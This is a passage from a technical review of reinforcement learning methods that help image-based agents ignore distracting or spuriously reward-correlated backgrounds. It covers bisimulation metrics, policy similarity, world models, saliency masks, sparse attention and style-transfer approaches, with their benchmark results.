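d(s₁, s₂) = max_a [ (1 − c)·|R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c·W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a)) ]

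R is the reward for action a, P is the distribution over next states, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability between two states takes effort proportional to the distance d between them. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, it reflects later differences in reward as well as immediate ones. The formula doesn't include pixels, so changing the video behind the walker doesn't change the distance.

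Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder to match this distance. Their method is called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). The maximum over actions is hard to compute for images, so DBC uses the actions the agent actually took. It draws random pairs of images from stored experience, with feature vectors z₁ and z₂, and minimises

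J = ( ‖z₁ − z₂‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ·W₂(P̂(z₁, a₁), P̂(z₂, a₂)) )²

P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next feature vector as a bell curve, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for bell curves. Suppose two rewards differ by 0.2 and the predicted next features are 1.0 apart. If γ is 0.99, the target distance between the two current feature vectors is 0.2 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.19, and the loss penalises any other distance. If two images show the same pose in front of different videos, the target distance is close to zero, so their features should be nearly the same.

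The main test used nine Control Suite tasks, with ten runs each. On plain backgrounds, a method that learns features by reconstructing the image generally did best. With natural videos in the background, DBC earned much higher returns than the reconstruction methods. In a driving simulator, DBC agents drove an average of 179 metres, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, a related method. However, DeepMDP's crashes were less severe. The driving experiment also had only three runs.

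### How much of the benefit comes from the distance?

DBC also trains its encoder in other ways, so its scores don't show how much the distance contributes. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these effects by testing SAC, DeepMDP and five methods that learn distances, on 370 combinations of Control Suite task and noise. DeepMDP trains its encoder to predict the reward and its own next feature vector, without comparing pairs of situations. Most of the distance-based methods also predict the next feature vector, which is called self-prediction.

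RAP, a distance-based method, did best in most of the image tasks, but SAC and DeepMDP also did well. DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods. For SAC and DeepMDP, the greyscale videos that most earlier studies used were barely harder than a clean background. A good score with those videos is therefore weak evidence that a special loss is filtering out the background.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector to a standard mean and spread, often mattered more than the distance. The table gives average scores out of 1,000, calculated from the published results, on six tasks where the agent receives numbers instead of images.

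| Method | Learns a distance? | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP with layer normalisation matched SimSR, the best distance-based method. SimSR already has a form of normalisation, and its success depended heavily on self-prediction.

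To measure filtering directly, Luo and colleagues defined a denoising factor:

DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the features of two observations that differ only in noise, and N is the average distance between the features of two randomly chosen observations. An encoder that ignores noise completely scores 1. They also trained a second encoder on the distance loss alone, using data collected by a SAC agent. This encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained on self-prediction alone. Adding the distance loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement, and they call the separate benefit of the distance loss marginal. The evidence for this is more direct for numerical inputs than for images, because the separate-encoder test used the same six tasks as the table.

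In theory the distance should work better than this. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact bisimulation metric assigns a distance of zero to observations that differ only in independent noise. But practical methods approximate distances that depend on the agent's current policy, and those distances don't guarantee the same result. The methods also rely on old data and imperfect predictions of the next state. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) adds that DBC's predictive model can lead the encoder to keep noise that is correlated over time, which would include a video.

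Researchers continue to use the idea. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), for example, adds a bisimulation loss to a model that plans by predicting future features.

### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the difference in reward with a difference in the best action:

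d*(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ·W(P*(x), P*(y))

Here π* is the best policy, D measures how much its action probabilities differ between situations x and y, and P* is the distribution over next states when the agent follows π*. Under this metric, called the policy similarity metric, two situations are close if the best policy takes the same action in both now and similar actions later, regardless of the rewards.

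"Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" argues that rewards can mislead, because situations with different rewards may call for the same actions, and situations with the same rewards may call for different ones. Its main example is a game in which a block slides to the right and must jump over an obstacle at the right moment. The obstacle can be in 26 places and the floor at 11 heights, which makes 286 tasks, and the agent trains on 18 of them. A reward-based similarity measure matched scenes in which the block was equally far from the start, although the right moment to jump depends on the distance to the obstacle. Scrolling scenery also shows how far the agent is from the start, so a reward-based measure may fail to remove it.

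To train the encoder, they match each image to the most similar situation in another task, then pull the pair's features together and push other features away. The table shows the percentage of unseen tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs. All three methods also used the random colour filter.

| Method | Training tasks spread widely | Training tasks close together | Training tasks chosen at random |
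|---|---|---|---|
| Random filter alone | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| With a reward-based distance | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| With policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

How the encoder was trained mattered as much as which distance it used. When Agarwal and colleagues trained it to match policy similarity using DBC's simpler kind of loss, the agent solved only 17.5% of the widely spread tasks.

Policy similarity can also preserve colours that matter. In another version of the game, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. The random filter made the agent worse at unseen red tasks because it made the colours harder to tell apart. Policy similarity improved results because red and green scenes require different actions.

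The drawback is that the method requires knowing, at least roughly, the best actions in the training levels. In the jumping game, it still worked well when the policy used to compute the distances took the wrong action up to 40% of the time.

In the video-background test, they trained agents with two videos and tested them with 30 new ones, over five runs. They calculated the distances using policies that DrQ had learned in 500,000 steps. In the fairest comparison, both methods started from those policies and trained for another 500,000 steps. Averaged over six tasks, DrQ scored 679 and DrQ with policy similarity scored 739. The largest gain was in walking, from 709 to 829. By the earlier formula, the choice between two videos would explain only about 0.2% of the variation in return over 500 episodes, so the improvement almost certainly comes from better performance in unfamiliar scenery.

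### World models that leave out the scenery

A world model learns to predict how the environment will change, so that an agent can practise on the predictions. Dreamer, a widely used example, compresses what it has seen into a list of numbers called a latent state. It must use those numbers to predict the reward and reconstruct every pixel of the image, much of which is usually background.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, trained three sizes of Dreamer on a running task. With a plain background, size hardly mattered. With a complex background, all three did much worse, but the larger models did better than the smaller ones. This suggests the background took up capacity the task needed.

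Their method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), uses two world models. The task model has a latent state s⁺ and the distractor model has a latent state s⁻. They maximise

task model: log q(o | s⁺, s⁻) + log q(r | s⁺)

distractor model: log q(o | s⁺, s⁻) + λ₁·log q(o | s⁻) − λ₂·max log q(r | s⁻)

The shared first term makes the two models reconstruct the image together, using a learned mask to combine their outputs. The λ₁ term makes the distractor model reconstruct as much of the image as it can by itself. The λ₂ term is adversarial. A small network learns to predict the reward from s⁻, and the distractor model learns to make those predictions fail. Both objectives also include a term that keeps the latent states predictable. The policy uses only s⁺.

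Over five runs, TIA learned three Control Suite tasks with greyscale driving videos in the background better than Dreamer, and also beat the published results for DBC. Predicting reward from s⁻ was about as inaccurate as always guessing the average, so the adversarial term worked as intended.

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) also considers whether the agent can control something. In its example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The best action depends only on the curtain, which the person controls and which affects the light. The weather also affects the light, but the person can't control it. The moving curtain scares away a bird, but the bird doesn't affect the light, and a distant plane is unrelated to both the person and the light.

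Their model divides the latent state into x, y and z. The y part is for things that evolve on their own, and z is for things that affect neither the reward nor anything else. Whatever doesn't fit there has to go into x, the only part the policy uses. The loss is

L = L_recon + α·( KL_x + β·KL_y + β·KL_z )

L_recon is the error in reconstructing images and rewards, and each KL term is the penalty for storing information in that part. With β below 1, the penalty for storing information is highest in x, so the model should keep x as small as possible.

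Wang and colleagues report better control than earlier methods across several kinds of distraction, in variants of the Control Suite and of RoboDesk, a simulated robot at a desk. In their example with a moving camera, x kept only the robot's position, while TIA's task model did not filter out the camera. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes the method's performance under distraction as moderate and more variable.

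Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, drop image reconstruction altogether. Their model maximises Σ log q(r_t | z_t), which measures how well the latent state z predicts the reward, while keeping

Σ KL( p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) ‖ q(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t) )

below a limit. This sum measures how much each new image changes the latent state from what the model had predicted without it. The next frame of a random video is hard to predict, so storing it uses up the allowance without improving the reward predictions.

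RePo did better than Dreamer, TIA, Denoised MDPs, DBC and two other methods on six Control Suite tasks with video backgrounds. It also did better than Dreamer on a real wheeled robot in a room where two televisions played random videos. After 15,000 steps of training, the robot reached its goal 62.5% of the time with RePo and never with Dreamer.

These models can still perform poorly with unfamiliar backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that RePo's encoder may behave erratically with new backgrounds. When they moved agents from static backgrounds to videos, they had to retrain the encoder to recover nearly all of the original performance, using ten pairs of matching recordings and up to 50,000 further steps. Fu and colleagues found that TIA performed well on new videos after training on other videos, but poorly after training on random noise.

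### A black background that goes with high reward

In the earlier Ninja example, the black level takes 24 steps and the blue one 50. Suppose all the black training levels are this short and all the blue ones this long. DBC's distance between the opening scenes then adds up the discounted differences in reward along the way. At step 24 the black level pays 10 points while the blue one pays nothing, and at step 50 the blue level pays 10 points after the black one has ended:

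d = 10 × 0.999^24 + 10 × 0.999^50 ≈ 9.76 + 9.51 = 19.27

The two scenes look equivalent apart from the sky, so the encoder can produce this distance only by using the background. The two values differ by only 0.25, so matching the distance could require a much stronger colour feature than estimating value does. If both levels took 24 steps, the distance would be zero and training would push the encoder to ignore the sky. In practice, the encoder's distance might be well below 19.27, because it would have to learn the difference backwards from the goal through many imperfect predictions.

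This seems to contradict a theorem by Zhang and colleagues, who prove that exact bisimulation features contain only the causes of present and future reward, and conclude that such features are robust to spurious correlations. The theorem is correct, and a black sky doesn't cause reward. But the theorem concerns exact distances between all the situations the game can produce, including long black levels, while the encoder learns only from the training levels, none of which is both long and black. Zhang and colleagues also assume that each image identifies the underlying state. In the opening scenes of this example, the image identifies the state only through the colour of the sky.

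TIA could fail differently, because it assumes that irrelevant features carry no information about reward. If a black sky predicts reward, the adversarial term penalizes the distractor model for encoding it. The sky still has to be reconstructed, so the task model may encode it instead, which would let the policy use it. The effect would probably be weak in Ninja, where reward is zero until the last step, and stronger in a task that gives reward at every step.

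RePo's limit on information works much better against a video than against a plain sky. Once the model has encoded a black sky, it can predict that the sky will stay black, so keeping the colour takes almost no additional information. If the two colours are equally common, storing which one it is takes about 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2) once per sequence, and may improve reward predictions at many later steps.

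Denoised MDPs offer some protection against misleading backgrounds. If the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the agent's actions and a part that doesn't, the model can put a background that predicts only the second part into y, which the policy never sees. In the Ninja example, however, the background correlates with the length of the level, which determines when the agent's movements earn reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if a hidden factor influences both something useful and something irrelevant, their model has to put all of it into x. A level's seed is such a factor, because it fixes both the layout and the background. They suggest that a more detailed model could remove the irrelevant part, but leave this for future work.

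Policy similarity does better if the two levels require the same actions, because the difference in reward then doesn't matter. But it also counts differences in later actions. If the agent has to jump at step 10 in the black level and at step 15 in the blue one, the best actions differ at both steps. Counting each difference as 1, the distance between the opening scenes is 0.999^10 + 0.999^15 ≈ 1.98, although the best first move is the same. The encoder can again tell the levels apart only by the sky. A lower γ would reduce this problem by giving later actions less weight.

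None of the video experiments tests these predictions. The formal framework that Luo and colleagues use even requires the noise to be independent of the task.

### Training environments that disagree

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) proposes finding features that predict reward in the same way across several training environments. One version runs statistical tests on individual variables to find the causes of reward. The other trains an encoder with a penalty similar to that of invariant risk minimisation, a supervised learning method that looks for features on which the same predictor works best in every environment.

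These methods can discard a black background if it goes with short levels in one environment and long levels in another. But if it goes with high reward in every training environment, comparing the environments can't distinguish it from a dependable cue like the coin in CoinRun.

In principle, this approach suits the chance coincidences in Procgen. A researcher could split 200 CoinRun levels into two groups of 100. A background that marks easy levels in one group would be no more likely than any other to mark them in the second. However, the background would explain about 33% of the variation in return by chance within each group, compared with 17% across all 200 levels, so it would be harder to tell which relationships were real. Splitting the levels wouldn't help with a built-in link, like the one between theme and height in Obstacle Tower.

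The best evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who trained agents in two environments from Song and colleagues' linear control problem, each with its own irrelevant inputs. Every method solved the training environments. But with new irrelevant inputs, a method based on invariant risk minimisation did very badly, as did a penalty on the policy's weights and extra layers. Policy similarity came close to the best possible result over 100 runs.

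The method succeeded because it merged situations from the two environments that called for the same actions now and later. The irrelevant inputs differed within each merged pair, so the policy couldn't use them to choose an action. This experiment comes much closer to testing false cues than the video experiments do. But the inputs were numbers, they predicted actions instead of reward, and finding the right pairs in a game with images would be much harder.

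### Control and adversarial training

Another option is to define relevance by what the agent can influence. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) does this with action-bisimulation, which replaces reward with information about the effects of actions. The agent's actions don't change the colour of the sky, so this training doesn't require the encoder to keep that colour, even if it predicts reward perfectly.

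Scrolling scenery is a problem for this approach because the clouds in Sonic, for example, respond to the agent's actions just as the character's position does. The approach can also discard too much. Wang and colleagues point out that a sailor can't control the wind but shouldn't ignore it. Fu and colleagues note that a model trained to infer a robot's actions from images easily captures the arm but may miss the object the arm is pushing.

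Keeping only what predicts reward can also discard information the agent needs. The position of a humanoid robot's centre of mass is enough to predict a reward for moving forward, but the robot may need to know its whole body's pose to choose its next movement. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* makes a similar criticism of bisimulation, which can miss things the agent needs to control if the reward doesn't depend on them.

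Adversarial training could in principle remove a false cue, but TIA applies it to the part of the model that the policy ignores. Applying the same loss to the policy's own features would also remove useful information, because coins and saws predict reward too. A better approach would be to train a small network to identify the background from the policy's features, and train the encoder to make that network fail, much as IDAAC hides the order of observations. This would require background labels, or a method that can find the background in an image without them.

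## Can an agent learn to separate or mask the background?

Agents can learn to hide much of the background, or to keep it out of the features they act on, which often helps a great deal in unfamiliar scenery. It may not help against a background that predicted reward in training. None of the papers behind the seven main methods tests a background deliberately correlated with reward. Four train agents in scenes with a fixed background, and the other three rely mainly on ordinary Procgen levels, where a background can predict reward only by chance. Most of the training signals give an agent no reason to hide a cue that helps it predict return.

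### Masks built from the network's own gradients

Saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN) use a saliency map during training instead of afterwards. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, compute which pixels most affect the estimated value Q(s, a). They keep the top 5% (2% in two tasks), set the rest to zero, and add two losses to SAC:

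L_C = ( Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a) )²

L_SL = error in predicting M from the features of an altered copy of s

M is the mask, which is 1 for every pixel kept and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the image by it. The first loss trains the network to estimate the same value from the few kept pixels as from the whole image. The second trains the encoder to locate those pixels even when a random photograph is overlaid on the scene at half opacity.

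The two losses work much better together. SAC averaged 126 over five Control Suite tasks in the `video_hard` setting, compared with 362 with the first loss added, 375 with the second, and 747 with both (SGQN).

SGQN assumes that the pixels the value network relies on are the right ones. If the network already uses the sky to predict value, the mask will probably keep some sky, and the first loss will then strengthen that dependence. The 5% limit offers little protection, because it leaves about 350 pixels of an 84 by 84 image, and a handful would be enough to tell a black sky from a blue one. Bertoin and colleagues mention backgrounds that correlate with progress as part of the problem, but they trained their agents against a fixed background.

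### A mask trained on value error

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) uses a small separate network, the Masker, to mask the background. The Masker adds only 0.2% to the agent's parameters. It multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, so the rest of the agent receives a partly darkened image. The Masker has no loss of its own and learns from the error in the agent's value estimates.

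The Masker leaves the walker's leg visible because hiding it makes values harder to predict. Hiding a harmless background doesn't change the prediction error, so the Masker wouldn't learn to do it without some added pressure. Grooten and colleagues therefore use the same half-strength photographs as SGQN. These change the background pixels each time the agent trains on the same moment, while the target value stays the same, so darkening those pixels makes the value estimates steadier.

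The table gives average scores on six tasks in `video_hard`. The agents without a mask are SAC and SVEA.

| | Ordinary training images | Random photographs blended in |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 | 481 |
| Mask | 183 | 664 |

Grooten and colleagues describe the Masker as learning from the reward signal alone, but without the photographs it brought almost no benefit.

They also trained a real robot arm to move its camera towards a red circle on a monitor. When videos played on the monitor, MaDi earned 0.74 per step near the end of an episode, compared with 0.47 for SVEA and 0.32 for SAC. MaDi earned 1.95 with a plain screen, so the videos still reduced its reward by more than half.

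In the Ninja example, value error would favour a Masker that leaves the sky visible. If the Masker darkened the blue sky completely, the two openings would look identical, and predicting their average value for both would be wrong by about 0.13 each time.

Blending in photographs wouldn't necessarily change this. In the blue channel, a pure blue pixel has the value 255 and a black one 0. After blending at half strength, the blue pixel lies between 127.5 and 255 and the black one between 0 and 127.5, whatever the photograph, so the network could still tell them apart. Real backgrounds are less distinct from one another, but there are usually many sky pixels to average over.

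### Limiting the connections between image and action

MaDi computes its mask from the image, so an unfamiliar background may produce a bad mask, just as it can mislead the policy the mask is meant to protect. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* by masking connections inside the network instead of pixels.

Their network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors called tokens, each tagged with its position. Attention layers then let every token take in information from the others. For each pair of tokens i and j, the network calculates a probability of keeping the connection and uses it to sample M_ij, which is 1 (keep) or 0 (cut). In the first layer, this probability depends only on those two tokens, so a strange object elsewhere in the image can't affect it. In later layers, the probability can depend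 on more of the image, but only through the connections that earlier layers kept.

An extra loss sets how many connections survive:

L_mask = ( α − N / N_max )²

N is the number of open paths from the tokens through all the layers to the action, and N_max is the number when none are cut. With α at 0.05, the target is to keep 5% of the paths open.

Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten Procgen games for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. They compared their method with a plain convolutional network, ordinary attention, and attention with a pixel mask like MaDi's. The table shows scores for six of the games, first on training levels and then on new ones.

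| Game | Convolutional | Attention | Attention with pixel mask | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 6.9 / 2.2 | 5.3 / 3.9 | 6.8 / 4.9 | 13.2 / 11.0 |
| BigFish | 9.7 / 2.4 | 14.4 / 11.3 | 15.8 / 12.0 | 26.5 / 21.6 |
| Chaser | 7.8 / 6.1 | 3.2 / 2.7 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 9.3 / 8.7 |
| Heist | 7.4 / 2.0 | 6.5 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 2.7 | 8.4 / 4.1 |
| CoinRun | 9.8 / 8.9 | 9.7 / 8.4 | 9.3 / 8.2 | 9.5 / 8.8 |
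| Maze | 9.3 / 4.7 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 6.3 / 4.5 | 9.8 / 5.4 |

Sparse attention nearly tripled the score of ordinary attention on new Dodgeball levels but added only 11% in Maze. Horsch and colleagues expected this difference because a Dodgeball player can mostly react to what is nearby, whereas finding a way through a maze requires information from nearly the whole maze. When they varied α, every degree of sparsity they tried helped in Dodgeball, but none helped much in Maze.

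Much of sparse attention's benefit over ordinary attention seems to come from the agents learning to play better. In eight of the ten games, training scores rose even more than test scores, widening the gap between training and new levels. Sparse attention raised the Maze training score from 5.8 to 9.8, so those agents mastered their 200 mazes, but very little of the improvement carried over to new ones. Compared with the convolutional network, sparse attention did narrow the gap in eight games. But in CoinRun, where scenery fills much of the screen, it did no better on new levels than the convolutional network.

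Horsch and colleagues also published maps of the agents' attention. In one Dodgeball training level, the agent with the pixel mask attended to its surroundings and to parts of the layout that could identify the level. In a new level, it attended to places with no obvious meaning, while the sparse agent still concentrated on the area around its character. These are single examples, but they fit the idea that pixel masks can fail in new levels.

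The limit on paths restricts the number of connections but not the information each one carries, so a single connection from a patch of sky could be enough for the policy to detect that the sky is black. Even cutting every connection from the open sky might not hide the colour, because the patch that contains the character usually contains some background too. Horsch and colleagues assume that the features of an image are fairly local and separate, and a sky colour that appears in most patches doesn't fit that assumption.

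### Searching for the style that changes the action

Two methods train a second network, the generator, to change how a scene looks, and train the policy to act the same anyway. The quantity they fight over is

KL[ π(a|x) ‖ π(a|x′) ]

where x is the original and x′ the restyled version. The generator tries to increase this difference and the policy tries to reduce it. A random colour filter changes everything indiscriminately, but a generator, like Zhang and Guo's method, can target a background the policy has come to depend on.

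*Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2023) describes ARPO, which sorts the agent's images into three groups by general appearance and trains a generator to redraw an image from one group in the style of another. A further loss trains the generator to turn the redrawn image back into the original, which should preserve the content.

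This resembles exchanging familiar backgrounds between levels, but it's less precise. The generator learns each group's look from whole images, so if the blue levels have more saws, it may add saws along with the blue sky. Three groups also can't represent CoinRun's 34 backgrounds separately, so a false cue that differs only within a group might survive.

ARPO's results are mixed. After training on 200 levels for 20 million steps, it had a higher average score on new levels than both plain PPO and PPO with coloured patches in five of the 16 Procgen games. But it scored 7.01 to PPO's 8.53 in CoinRun, and 2.88 to PPO's 6.40 in BossFight. Each game had only three runs. In Rahman and Xue's sample images, the generator also changes the texture of objects that matter, which may explain the poor results.

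SAR, a method from 2022, restyles the encoder's features instead of the image. Lee, Ahn and Park, in *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, use

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel across the whole image, and the generator chooses the replacements γ and β. They also mix styles by giving one observation the μ and σ of another. The assumption is that these overall statistics capture style, while the arrangement of features within the image captures content.

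A plain sky fits this assumption well because it covers enough of the image to dominate the averages. Mixing can then give the features of a level with a black background the colour statistics of one with a blue background without changing the reward, which is almost the same as swapping the backgrounds. Mixing should help less with a scrolling cloud, because it leaves the cloud's position unchanged. Like DrAC, SAR also penalises differences in predicted value.

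On eight Procgen games, SAR had an average rank of 2.9 among eight methods, just ahead of UCB-DrAC at 3.1. On the Distracting Control Suite, it ranked first among five methods, but all the scores were very low. In the walking task with moderate distractors, SAR scored 139 out of a possible 1,000 and DrQ scored 126. SAR had not learned the task well even without distractors, where it scored only 325 and DrQ scored 930.

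### Separating content from style, and relevance from content

*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (T2RD) splits the encoder's output into 100 numbers for content, μ, and 100 for style, ε. (These symbols have nothing to do with SAR's statistics.) SAC receives only the content. Three losses shape the split, where a prime marks anything computed from an altered copy of the image:

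L_consis = ‖ μ′ − μ ‖²

L_recon = ‖ z − D(μ′, ε) ‖²

L_dynamic = ‖ P(μ′, a) − μ_next ‖²

The first keeps the content the same when the image changes colour or has a photograph blended in. For the second, a network D is trained to rebuild the original image's features z from the altered copy's content μ′ and the original's style ε. Any trace of the altered look in μ′ would conflict with ε and make the reconstruction less accurate. For the third, a network P predicts the content of the next image from the current content and the agent's action.

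Content may not be relevant to the task. The paper's example is the agent's shadow, which keeps its shape when colours change and so could end up in μ. The third loss is meant to remove such content by requiring μ to predict what happens next.

This probably doesn't work for shadows. A shadow moves with the body, so the body's pose and the next action predict it very well. Like RePo's limit on information, the loss discourages content that is hard to predict rather than content that is irrelevant. In two robot-arm tasks, removing the third loss lowered the average score from 24.1 to 22.6 and from about 156 to 146, which is small compared with the variation between runs. The paper reports that this loss matters more in two Control Suite tasks.

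All the agents trained in a fixed scene. The table gives averages over five Control Suite tasks, calculated from the published scores. PIE-G uses an encoder pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

| Method | `color_hard` | `video_easy` | `video_hard` |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| PIE-G | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |

Of the ten methods, T2RD had the highest score in nine of the 15 combinations of task and setting. But SGQN, which is four years older, has a better average in `video_hard`. In the walking task, SGQN scored 739 and T2RD scored 444. T2RD's largest lead over SGQN was in swinging up the pole, where it scored 725 against 544.

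Small differences in this table shouldn't count for much. When Grooten and colleagues ran SGQN themselves, it averaged 741 on the same five tasks in `video_easy`, far below the 906 that Bertoin and colleagues reported. The two teams averaged their scores differently, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The choice of altered images also has a large effect on scores. In a task where a finger spins an object, T2RD scored 227 in `video_hard` with the random colour filter alone, 464 with blended photographs alone and 833 with a random mixture of the two. Giving SVEA the same mixture raised its score from 335 to 650. In this task and the pole task, the mixture accounts for about 60% of T2RD's lead over SVEA.

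Suppose T2RD trained on levels where a black sky went with high returns. If the alterations disguised the colour well enough, the first loss would push it out of μ. But SAC's value error also trains the encoder, and it would pull the colour back in. The paper's theoretical argument relies on this pull, since the value error should make μ distinguish situations with different rewards. Whether μ kept the colour would depend on the balance between the losses. A background's pattern is more likely than its colour to survive the alterations, and the first loss would then do little to keep it out.

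T2RD has an acknowledged weakness in tasks where style matters. For example, a robot that navigates by the texture of the ground could lose the information it needs.

### Keeping a world model's predictions consistent

Unfamiliar backgrounds cause an extra problem for agents that plan with a world model. TD-MPC2, one such agent, encodes the current image as a latent state and predicts several steps ahead from it before choosing an action. An unfamiliar background distorts the first latent state, and the error can grow with each predicted step.

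VIGOR, from Park and colleagues, tries to stop this at both points. It shifts every training image by a few pixels and also blends a random photograph into half of them. The main loss is

L_DC = ‖ ẑ_{t+h} − z_{t+h} ‖²

where ẑ_{t+h} is the latent state the model predicts h steps ahead and z_{t+h} is the encoding of the real image at that step, shifted but not blended. A prediction that starts from a blended image must therefore end up in the same place as the real, undisturbed future. A second loss keeps the encoder's features for the blended and unblended versions of an image close together.

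The table gives average returns in altered scenes over ten runs. Robosuite is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. SRM, which removes random spatial frequencies from the training images, was the strongest competing method.

| Method | Control Suite, six tasks | Robosuite, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |
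| SRM | 752 | 92 |

VIGOR made a large difference to both world models. Its lead over SRM is only 3.4% on the Control Suite. On Robosuite it is 44%, but this falls to 16% if you drop the highest and lowest quarters of scores, so some very good results account for much of the lead.

The prediction loss matters most when the scenery changes a lot. Park and colleagues removed each loss in turn on two tasks from each suite. Without the prediction loss, agents reached 89% of VIGOR's score on the Control Suite but only 46% on Robosuite. Without the encoder loss, they reached 93% and 88%. Agents trained with photographs blended into every image, instead of half of them, reached 62% of VIGOR's score on the Control Suite and 79% on Robosuite.

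In the two Robosuite tasks, VIGOR's average still fell from 332 in the easiest altered scenes to 146 in the most extreme ones. Park and colleagues also found that unseen camera angles remain difficult, because VIGOR addresses changes in appearance, not geometry.

VIGOR's consistency losses don't involve reward, so they wouldn't encourage the latent states to encode a background just because it predicted return. But the same states are also trained to predict reward and value, and that training would encourage them to encode it. As with RePo, a plain black sky would be easy to predict. The blended photographs would do the most to discourage encoding the sky, but they would remove the cue only if they made black and blue skies hard to tell apart.
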